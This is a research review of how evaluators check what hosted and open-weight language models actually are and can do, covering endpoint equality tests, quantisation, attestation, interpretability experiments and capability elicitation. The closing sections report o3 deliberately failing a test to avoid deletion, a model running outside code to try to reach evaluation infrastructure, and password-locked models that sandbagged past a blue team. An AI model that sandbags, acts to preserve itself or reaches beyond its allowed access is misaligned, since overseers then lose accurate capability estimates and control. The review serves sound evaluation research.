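Suppose two reference responses agree at 24% of positions on average, and so do two API responses, but a reference response and an API response agree at only 18%. The distance is 0.24 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.12. If the API ran the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about 24% and the distance would be close to zero. The test doesn't require an answer key, so customers can run it on their own kind of work.

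A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. Gao and colleagues altered models in known ways, such as rounding the weights or adding a hidden watermark to the text, and found a median power of 77.4% with ten responses per prompt. Power was much lower when the only difference was between 32-bit and 16-bit numbers.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, had less success with the same test, which detected quantised versions of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters less than 20% of the time. So the test's power varies a lot with the model and the alteration, and passing it is only weak evidence that two systems are identical.

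Failing the test is much stronger evidence that the systems differ. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints from nine providers serving four of Meta's Llama models. They used a stricter 1% threshold and accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine. Chance alone should have produced less than one failure, but 11 endpoints failed. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed optimisations that alter the output. All the endpoints from Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed; the paper discloses this connection.

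A system can give a different distribution of answers without being worse. When Gao and colleagues compared pairs of systems on a programming test, the distance between two systems' answer distributions explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap.

More recent monitoring suggests that differences between providers have persisted. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares an endpoint with its own earlier behaviour every few hours, using 800 short requests each time. In controlled trials, the system detected a new model, new serving software or coarser rounding at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6. In November 2025, the open model Kimi K2 was completely stable on the API of its developer, Moonshot, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's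 endpoint for the same model flagged a change.

An alarm may have an innocent cause. In December, the system flagged another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed.

### How much the provider changes a benchmark score

Epoch AI tested five open models on GPQA-Diamond, changing only the provider. Scores differed between providers for every model, by more for some models than for others. Epoch AI concludes that bugs and instability at API providers are the largest source of evaluation errors.

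Most of the causes Epoch AI found are mundane. Some providers returned empty answers or cut answers off before they reached the length limit. Others enforced a lower length limit than they advertised. The model gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of this benchmark, so Epoch AI had to exclude several providers that did not allow that many.

A wrong setting can be harder to spot than a truncated answer. OpenRouter did not pass Amazon Bedrock the correct reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long gpt-oss reasons before answering, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. A tester who used only Bedrock through OpenRouter might have concluded that extra reasoning does not help.

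Providers also served the then new GLM-4.6 noticeably less well than the established Qwen3. They usually fix such bugs over the following weeks or months, but evaluators want to test a model as soon as it comes out, when the service is least reliable. A low score in the first week may therefore reflect the hosting more than the weights.

Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. This is a reasonable way to measure delivered performance, since a customer gets nothing from a failed request, but a poor way to measure capability. For its regular benchmark results, Epoch AI normally resolves such errors before it publishes a score.

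The API format can also affect a model's score. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that its model's score on tau-bench, which tests an agent with simulated users, differed by 23 percentage points between MiniMax's own format and the industry's standard one.

Even a provider with the right weights and no bugs may offer a different service. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, measured hosted open models in the last quarter of 2025. Prices for the same model tended to be close to the developer's own, while speed, maximum input length and the handling of errors varied much more. They did not check whether the weights were the same, but a provider that accepts only short inputs cannot run a test with very long documents, whatever its weights.

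### Reduced precision

Quantisation, the rounding of weights to save memory, often has little effect on benchmark scores. When Cai and colleagues rounded Llama 3 70B to 8 bits, its score on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU fell from 78.2% to 77.8%. The rounded version scored higher than the original on another benchmark, GPQA-Diamond.

Some providers now store each number in as few as 4 bits, which allow only 16 different values. *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, a 2026 article in the newsletter collectgarbage, compared three endpoints for the model GLM 5.2. Its developer, Z.AI, released and serves it at 8 bits, while DeepInfra and Parasail serve 4-bit versions. The comparison ran 30 hard mathematics problems three times on each endpoint.

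Z.AI's endpoint solved 88 of 90 attempts, and the 4-bit endpoints solved 82 and 85. Typical answers from the 4-bit endpoints were also 6% to 7% longer. Five of their attempts reached the limit of 65,536 tokens without giving an answer, while none of Z.AI's did. Customers pay for every token, including those in failed attempts, so each solved problem cost 11% more on DeepInfra than on Z.AI, even though DeepInfra's list price was 32% lower. Parasail charged the same price per token as Z.AI, but each solved problem cost 40% more.

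The price figures are weak evidence. Two runaway answers account for nearly all of Parasail's extra cost, and the difference in the number of runaway answers is not statistically significant. The newsletter also chose problems that Z.AI's endpoint had already solved once, which biases the comparison in Z.AI's favour. Model Equality Testing gives stronger evidence of a change, since both 4-bit endpoints produced a different distribution of answers from Z.AI's.

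The number of bits alone does not predict the damage, though. DeepSeek trained another model, V4 Flash, to work at 4 bits. The newsletter compared DeepSeek's endpoint for V4 Flash with two 4-bit endpoints and found no significant difference in the distribution or typical length of answers.

Accuracy benchmarks can miss the increase in answer length seen with GLM 5.2. According to the newsletter, NVIDIA's own tests of a 4-bit GLM 5.2 show scores falling by at most 0.81 points and rising on three of five benchmarks. In the newsletter's pilot, answers were longer than usual only on problems that require long reasoning, so tests with easy problems can miss the change too.

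### What snapshots and fingerprints can guarantee

If a provider keeps its promise not to change a snapshot, customers avoid deliberate updates like the one to ChatGPT's GPT-4o. OpenAI's endpoints showed little sign of change in 2025, which is encouraging. But keeping a snapshot fixed doesn't prevent faults like Anthropic's, which arose in the routing and software around the model.

Behavioural fingerprints, which include all the statistical tests above, can detect accidental changes without the provider's help. They are much weaker against a provider that wants to hide a change, and Cai and colleagues describe several ways to hide one.

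The provider might recognise the test, because benchmark questions are public and a request containing only the letter "x" stands out from normal traffic. It could then answer test requests with the genuine model and everything else with a cheaper one.

A provider might also substitute another model or version for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a model's responses with those of an 8-bit version, Model Equality Testing detected the change no more often than its 5% false-alarm rate. If the substitute scores 10 points lower, replacing 20% of responses lowers the average score by only 2 points. The provider could still save considerable money, and customers whose requests go to the substitute get the full drop in quality.

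Finally, a provider can restrict what testers see. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter. Whatever the reason, this stopped Chauvin and colleagues from sending their one-token requests through OpenRouter, although OpenAI's own API still accepted them.

Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using two sets of test prompts. Anyone could check a service with the public set, while auditors would keep the other set secret, change it regularly and send it from accounts that look like those of ordinary customers. If a provider has tuned its system to pass the public prompts, the secret ones should still reveal a change. This makes cheating riskier but does not solve occasional substitution.

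The tester of a closed model has no independent copy to compare it with. If the provider has always served a weaker version than it advertised, the model's behaviour will still look stable.

### Attestation, and what it leaves open

Hardware attestation checks the system directly instead of inferring its identity from its answers. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that protects programs and data from tampering, even by the machine's operator.

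1. The provider loads the weights and the serving software into the sealed area.
2. The hardware computes hashes of what the provider loaded and signs a report that contains them.
3. The system signs each answer with a key that the report ties to this particular setup.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the system that an auditor examined.

Any change to the measured components produces a different attestation report. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore expect attestation to detect a new model version even if the provider has trained it to imitate the old one on every known test. The customer still has to trust the hardware maker, and the method fails if the provider controls the whole attestation process.

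The slowdown seems bearable. When Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor, the sealed environment reduced output by 15% with a single user but by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. Cryptographic proofs could in principle do the same job without special hardware, but Chauvin and colleagues note that one such system takes several minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model.

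The greater obstacle is that attestation depends on providers' cooperation. They would need to publish hashes and let outsiders inspect the serving software, since a hash of secret software shows only that it hasn't changed. Ristea and Mavroudis add that commercial AI services do not yet have the key-management systems that attestation would require.

Attestation also covers only the components that the hardware measures. If the report contains only a hash of the weights, the provider can add a new system prompt to every request or apply a stricter filter to the answers, and the hash will still match. A router outside the sealed area can also send some requests to another model, which the customer can detect only by checking the signature on every answer.

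Including the prompts, filters and routing rules in the report would close these gaps, but the report would then change very often. Anthropic's looser biology filter for Fable 5 would have produced a new report, and so would a minor software update that didn't affect the answers. Customers would know that something had changed but would have to rerun tests to learn whether it mattered. A matching report also doesn't show that the system works properly. If an auditor had approved Anthropic's software with the compiler bug in it, every faulty answer would have carried a valid signature.

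Changes outside the weights can have serious effects. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, received a version with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. A hash of Grok's weights would not have revealed any of these changes.

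## What can be learned from fixed weights that an API cannot show?

Evaluators who download a model's weights can rerun the same file and inspect the calculation that turns a text into token probabilities. In today's language models, this calculation passes through dozens of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token, and the next layer works on these lists. Anyone running the weights can record the activations, overwrite them partway through the calculation, or train the weights further.

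| Experiment | What changes | What stays the same | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the probability of every possible next token | Nothing | Weights and text | How probable any answer is, including answers the model would not give |
| Switch off or replace some activations | Those activations, during one calculation | Weights, text and all other inputs | Whether the output depends on them |
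| Add a direction to the activations | The activations at one layer, by a chosen amount | Weights, text and all other inputs | Whether pushing that way changes behaviour as predicted |
| Train further on chosen data | The weights | Starting weights, other training material and test | What that data does to this model |

Experimenters don't need their own copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders run such experiments through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights.

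### Reading the probabilities

An API that returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens is enough for some purposes, such as comparing "A" and "B" on a multiple-choice test, but not for finding the probability of a text that the model would not produce itself.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, needed such probabilities to find out whether a model had learned certain facts. They used WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of biology knowledge related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on it, and three models all answered the same 405 questions correctly from the options alone, without seeing the question. In the alternative version, the model never sees the options side by side. The tester places each option after the question in turn and computes its average log probability per token,

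(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | question, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where t₁ to tₙ are the option's tokens. The option with the highest average counts as the answer. A model that scored 52.8% on the original test scored 36.3% this way. The second version leaves out questions that need all the options in view, and it is harder in general, so the drop isn't purely a measure of guessing. But it is a warning against taking the 52.8% as a measure of knowledge.

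### Adding a direction

If a model tends to decline questions on which its answer has a low probability, that low probability may reflect something inside the model that causes it to decline. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They began with GPT-4o, which they could reach only through OpenAI's API. They gave it 1,000 four-option factual questions and recorded the probability of each chosen answer, then asked the same questions with a fifth option for not answering. GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6% of the questions, and a low probability in the first round was by far the best predictor of when it would decline.

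This is still a correlation. An obscure question might lower the probability of the answer and separately make the model decline. To distinguish the two effects, an experimenter has to change the model's confidence without changing the question. The team did this with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google DeepMind, where most of the team works.

1. From a separate set of questions that Gemma had answered correctly, they chose 25 on which its answer was much more probable than the option to abstain, and 25 on which the margin was small.
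2. They averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt within each group. Subtracting the low-margin average from the high-margin one gives a direction, v.
3. They scaled v to 3% of the usual size of the activations at that layer.
4. They ran 500 new questions and replaced the activations r at one layer with r + αv, for values of α between −2 and 2.

The weights, questions and prompt stayed the same, and Gemma always output its most likely token, so random sampling did not affect the results. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions at one extreme of α and 7.0% at the other, averaged over layers 30 to 40.

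When the model answered, it was right 59.2% of the time at the cautious extreme and 53.7% at the bold extreme. On a test that gives credit only for correct answers, the same weights would therefore have scored about 20% at the cautious extreme and 50% at the bold extreme on the same questions.

The experiment is very good evidence that this direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence, because the two groups in step 1 also differed in how probable abstaining was. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), a follow-up on a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, tried to separate such signals. It took the direction linked to the confidence that the model states in words and removed whatever it shared with the direction linked to answer probabilities. Pushing the model towards low confidence along what was left still made it abstain more.

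### Information that the model does not use

A simpler way to study activations is to train a probe, a small formula that predicts some property from them. If a probe can predict from the activations whether a statement is true, the activations contain information about truth, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, points out that activations can include leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

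In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a question, its own earlier answer, a line break, and then instructions to rate its confidence in that answer. Using probes, they could predict the coming rating from the model's activations at the line break and at the very next token.

To find out which of these the model relies on, the researchers replaced the tokens of the answer with an uninformative average, and the stated confidence collapsed to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at a single token and a single layer, leaving everything else corrupted, and measured

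recovery = (restored − corrupted) / (original − corrupted).

Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token had no effect (−1.4%). A researcher with only a probe would have found the rating in both places and could not have told which one affected the confidence.

The line break might have carried the answer itself rather than a judgement about it, so the researchers transplanted its activations between different questions. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one by more than a swap between two questions of equal confidence did. The 24.3% is also consistent with substantial contributions from other routes, and the researchers regard this route as dominant but not the only one.

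Probes that seem to detect lying or truthfulness deserve the same caution. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly and examined a published truth probe on it. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by how strongly the probe weights each one and, separately, by how strongly each one affects the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

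Removing 16 features that appeared on both lists flipped 13.0% of the model's answers. Removing 16 that mattered only to the probe flipped 6.1%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1.0%. On statements not used to choose the features, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. In one set of 800, 86 of the 90 flipped answers went from "True" to "False", regardless of which was correct, so even the effective features did not act as a switch for honesty.

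A failed probe does not show that a model lacks the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations at the objects' positions affected the model's count, although probes could barely recover the count from them. In the final layers, probes recovered the count easily, but changing the activations there had no effect on the model's count.

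### When an intervention breaks the model's normal working

Interventions can also mislead, because overwriting part of the activations can create a combination that no real text would produce, and the later layers may then respond in a way they otherwise never do. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that such unnatural states are common across a wide range of methods. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), an intervention can even produce the predicted result by activating a pathway that is normally inactive, though researchers dispute how often this happens.

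The confidence study checked for this by comparing altered activations with the natural variation between questions. Restoring the line break and restoring the next token disturbed the activations by similar amounts, but only restoring the line break affected the rating, which is hard to explain as general damage. The steering results are a little less secure. At the stronger of the two main settings, the similarity between steered and original activations fell to about 0.992, while 95% of natural comparisons were at 0.998 or above. The weaker setting also worked, and it stayed within the natural range.

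### Training models that differ only in their data

Further training shows what new data adds to a finished model. LeakScale trained two adapters on different halves of an answer list, and evaluators use further training to bring out abilities that prompting misses. But it cannot show what a model would have been like without part of its original training data, which requires training an otherwise identical model from the beginning without that data.

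O'Brien and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. All had the same architecture and trained on 550 billion tokens, with 500 billion in the main stage and 50 billion from a more selective mix in the last stage. The researchers trained one model on the full data. For another, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of words associated with hazardous biology. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage and 9.4% in the last. For a third model, they used the same filter in the main stage and a more discriminating one in the last, where a classifier rechecked flagged documents.

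On the 868 WMDP-Bio questions left after removing the guessable ones, the model trained on the full data scored 43.2%, and the two models trained on filtered data scored 34.7% and 33.9%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed about half of the score above chance. On the version that compares token probabilities, the filtered models scored close to chance. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the score was 45.7% with the full data and only slightly lower, at 44.7%, with the milder filter.

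This is the difference Y(w₁, s, h, q) − Y(w₀, s, h, q) with the training data as the only deliberate change, so it supports a causal claim much better than a comparison of two companies' models does. The researchers also tested another explanation for the gap, that filtering had removed multiple-choice practice as well as biology. Extra practice on multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the full-data model and a filtered model by about 2 points each, so the gap between them remained.

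The experiment identifies a fairly broad cause, though. The word list caught harmless biology along with the hazardous kind, and the filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text a second time to reach the same number of tokens. The experiment measures the combined effect of removing some text and repeating other text, and does not show which documents mattered.

It also shows how much a capability claim depends on the test setup. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training meant to restore the knowledge, far longer than earlier safeguards had lasted. But they answered well when given a relevant scientific abstract before each question, so a search tool could supply the facts missing from their weights.

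### Weights without data

Few outsiders can do such experiments on the models people use, because most developers who publish weks keep the training data private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), an analysis of 2.2 billion downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found that models with open weights alone overtook fully open-source ones in 2025.

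With weights alone, a researcher can establish that a model has an ability and which activations the ability depends on, but not where it came from. The Olmo models are an exception because the Allen Institute for AI also publishes their training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Anyone can run the same test on each checkpoint and see when the score rose.

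*How2Everything* (2026) did this for OLMo 2 with a benchmark of how-to instructions. Pretraining is the long first stage, midtraining is a short stage on selected data, and post-training teaches the model to act as an assistant.

| Model | After pretraining | After midtraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 1.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 10.4 | 22.3 | 27.4 |

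The largest jump came in midtraining, but someone with only the final 7-billion-parameter model would see just its score of 27.4 and might credit the assistant training. In a more striking case, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during midtraining, which accounts for less than 2% of the tokens, then slipped to 54.4 after a further stage of training on longer texts.

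Checkpoints show when a gain appeared but not what caused it, because midtraining changes both the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the data. To test the cause, a researcher can start from the last pretraining checkpoint and repeat only the short midtraining stage with different data, which takes much less compute than also repeating pretraining on trillions of tokens. If the training data is available, they can also search it for test questions, as Spiesberger and colleagues did for Olmo 3.

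Even published checkpoints need checking. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) found that the main file for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model differed from the final midtraining checkpoint it should have matched. The larger OLMo 2 models are averages of several midtraining runs, so no single series of checkpoints leads to the finished model.

### The cost of large models

The largest open-weight models are also too big for most laboratories to examine internally. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At 4 bits each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which fills the memory of about ten Nvidia H200 processors and leaves out the extra memory needed to process text. Gemma 3 27B needs 54 gigabytes at 16 bits and fits on one H200. Further training of a large model takes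 several times more memory than running it.

Evidence from open-weight models is only as current as the models themselves, and the best of them trail the closed ones by a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in hacking skills. The lag may be larger than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post covering 17 benchmarks, estimated it at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones.

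But the activation experiments described above used models of 7 to 31 billion parameters, several of them from 2024 and 2025. These models are much more than 93 days behind the strongest closed models.

### Do the results hold for closed models?

One counterexample in Gemma is enough to refute the general claim that a successful probe proves a model uses the information. Positive findings, such as where a model computes its confidence or how much a filter reduces its knowledge, are harder to apply to other models.

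When a finding holds in unrelated open models, there is some reason to hope it also holds in closed ones. The confidence study repeated its experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and on Magistral Small, a French model that reasons at length before answering. Restoring the activations at the line break worked in both, but switching them off had no effect in Magistral, apparently because its written reasoning contained copies of the same information. Most of the strongest closed models also reason at length, so Magistral is probably the better guide to them.

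A trend across model sizes is more informative than a result at one size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The filter became more effective as the models grew. At the largest size, removing individual medical tokens left a model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered one trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. This trend is a reason to expect some effect in larger models, and together with O'Brien and colleagues' result it makes a reversal unlikely. It does not show how large the effect would be in a model a thousand times larger.

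Other trends reverse from one model to another. Post-training raised the how-to score of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by 5 points but slightly lowered that of the 1-billion-parameter model in the same family. Studies of contamination disagree in a similar way. Rewording eliminated the gains from exposure in Schaeffer and colleagues' small models, but not in the larger Olmo 3.

Details of internal layout are the least likely to carry over from one model to another. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) traced three mechanisms in six open models. The best predictor of their layout was the design of the attention heads, which move information between tokens, rather than the number of parameters. Each mechanism sat in one or two heads in models whose heads share part of their work to save memory, but was spread out and hard to remove cleanly in the others. An outsider who doesn't know a closed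 model's design cannot tell which pattern to expect. Even successive versions of a model can differ. The follow-up on Gemma 4 could separate two confidence signals that pointed in nearly the same direction in Gemma 3.

An outsider can test part of a finding on a closed model by checking whether the model's outputs match what the finding implies. In the abstention study, for example, GPT-4o, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen all abstained more when the probability of their answer was low, as expected if all four work the way the steering experiment suggests Gemma does. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of questions, too few to analyse. When the researchers told the models to abstain below a stated level of confidence, the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen barely worked on Gemma, so the researchers had to generate 20 rewordings to find a better one.

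Matching behaviour makes a shared mechanism more plausible, but two different mechanisms can produce the same answers. Only OpenAI, or someone it gives access to GPT-4o's activations, can run the experiment that would determine whether GPT-4o shares the mechanism.

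## When a model fails a test, is it unable, badly tested or holding back?

A model's capability is the highest score it reaches under any reasonable setup, so a genuine pass proves the capability if it is repeated often enough to rule out luck. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed under one setup. The model may be unable to do the task, or the evaluator may have given it poor tools or too little time. The model may also have refused, or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

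How strongly a failure counts against a capability depends on how often the test would have revealed it. Suppose a test brings out the ability in a share d of the models that have it, and models without it never pass. After a failure,

odds that the model has the ability = earlier odds × (1 − d).

If a model is initially as likely as not to have an ability, failing a test with d = 0.5 still leaves a one-in-three chance that it has the ability. With d = 0.95, the chance falls to about 5%.

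A pass doesn't count if the model cheated. UK AISI describes a hacking test that no model could solve because of a configuration mistake. One model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the evaluation infrastructure. If that had worked, the model would have "passed" without doing the task. The models' failures weren't evidence of inability either, because the task was impossible.

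### Observations that help

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The score stays low with better tools, larger budgets, refusals removed and further training | All of the access listed below |
| Weak elicitation | The score rises with a better prompt or scaffold, more tokens or more attempts | An ordinary API and enough money |
| Refusal | The model declines, and a version trained not to refuse does the task | An API to see the refusal; a special version or further training to see what it hides |
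| Sandbagging | The model's reasoning contains a plan to fail, its internal signals suggest deception, or a tiny amount of training restores a skill | Full reasoning text, activations or the ability to train the model |

A single observation rarely shows why a model failed a test. If its score jumps after a little training, the original test may have elicited its ability poorly, the model may have been sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), or the training may have taught it something new.

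Refusals are usually the easiest to identify. Some come from a provider's filters, but a model can also refuse because of its training, even with the filters off. Developers get around this with a "helpful-only" version, which they train to comply with harmful requests. Anthropic used one to test whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign. The finished model refused. The helpful-only version tried but performed well below the level needed to run a campaign by itself, which is much better evidence of inability than the refusal.

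### Larger budgets and more attempts

Most benchmarks limit how many tokens a model can use and accept only one answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) relaxed both limits for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the newest of which were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens and submit up to 999 answers. When the text grew too long, the model summarised its earlier work. In half the attempts the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, while in the rest it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

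| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Gain from the larger limit | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
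| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so adding them would count some successes twice. The averages also hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems.

An attempt counted as a success if any of its repeated answers was right, so the gains from repetition need careful interpretation. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model was told which ones were right and 9.3 when it was not. The larger figure is relevant to hacking, because a hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked. A patient asking for a diagnosis has no such check. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

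Newer models can make better use of a large token budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while most of the later ones kept gaining. Testing both generations at 1 million tokens would therefore underestimate the newer models' ability by more and make progress look slower than it was.

An evaluator can check whether the budget was large enough by looking at how fast the score is still rising at the limit. If y(B) is the score with a budget of B tokens, McFadyen and colleagues calculate

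g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

the gain to expect from a tenfold increase if the trend continues. A score that rises from 60% at 25 million tokens to 63% at 50 million gives a g of about 10 points. McFadyen and colleagues treat anything below 1 as a plateau. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models with results, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, were still above that threshold at 50 million tokens. Failures on those challenges are weak evidence of inability.

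A model that runs out of tokens on a test may do little better with a larger budget. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model regularly hit its token limit on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, but a much larger budget barely improved its success rate. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that Cybench scores did rise with spending, but on a benchmark of defensive security work, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some other runs. When scores plateau, the model may have reached the limit of its ability, or the scaffold may make poor use of extra tokens.

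### OpenAI's worst-case training

When the weights are public, users can retrain the model as well as prompt it. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst that someone could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They trained the model to stop refusing, then trained one version for biology, with web browsing, and another for hacking.

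The original model scored zero on a set of free-response biology questions because it declined to answer them. The retrained model beat the expert baseline of about 20% on those questions, but it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. Most of the overall improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding browsing.

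The original model never refused the hacking tests, so there was no refusal to remove. Training on 264 practice challenges raised its score on professional-level ones by less than the margin of error. Other methods, such as training on a stronger model's solutions, added at most four points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but might get caught doing so on a live system.

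Overall, the retrained models scored below OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. They scored somewhat higher in biology than other open-weight models, but Wallace and colleagues had not given those models the same training. The comparison therefore probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to the other models, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little risk.

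The result is less reliable as an estimate of the worst case. Many of the hacking failures were general, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach, and OpenAI acknowledges that a better scaffold might help. The training sets were also small. The weights have not changed since release, but attackers can now use the methods and tools of late 2026.

### Looking for sandbagging in the answers

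O'Brien's policy report *Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment in which o3, while taking a chemistry test, came across a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test. The experimenters could tell this because o3 wrote out its reasoning. The experiment shows that a model can sandbag without being told to, but because the situation was contrived, it doesn't show how often models sandbag on ordinary tests.

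An evaluator who can't see the model's reasoning might look for scores lower than guessing would produce. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that psychologists use this method to catch people who fake memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who guesses gets about 25 right on average, and 16 or fewer only about 2% of the time. A much lower score suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them.

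The check did not work on small language models told to underperform. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B mostly favoured particular answer positions, whatever the options said. If the right answers are spread evenly across positions, this gives a score near chance, as it would if the model didn't know the answers. The skew towards certain positions is a clue that the model is holding back, but a more capable model could avoid it by imitating a natural pattern of mistakes.

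### An auditing game

Researchers study sandbagging by training models to hide a skill, so that they know in advance the skill is there. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained a model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a weak model's answers otherwise. The password gives no help with the task, so the difference between the scores with and without it shows how much ability the model was hiding.

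In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used such models in a contest at UK AISI. A red team prepared five models, two of which showed certain skills only when given a password. A blue team had to find those two without wrongly flagging the others.

| Model | What the red team did | Blue team without training access | Blue team with training access |
|---|---|---|---|
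| Cedar | Made it hide many skills | Missed | Caught |
| Oak | Made it hide its skill at hacking puzzles | Caught | Missed |
| Maple | Made it switch languages while reasoning | Wrongly accused | Cleared |
| Baobab | Made it overuse double negatives | Wrongly accused | Wrongly accused |
| Yew | Padded a small model to look bigger | Wrongly accused | Wrongly accused |

In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. It classified one model correctly and named Cedar, which was sandbagging, as the only model fit to deploy.

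Cedar's mistakes looked natural because the red team had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model. Asked to count the musical instruments in a list of household objects, Cedar gave the correct answer, 11, with the password and 8 without it. The weaker model answered 6. All three answers came with plausible working. The blue team also misjudged Yew, a small model with inactive layers added. The team thought Yew was a larger model, so it found Yew's ordinary failures suspicious.

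Changing the prompt was no more reliable. The team tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for unusual improvements. Unrelated prompts sometimes raised innocent models' scores as much as sandbagging models' scores, and Cedar improved less than some innocent models.

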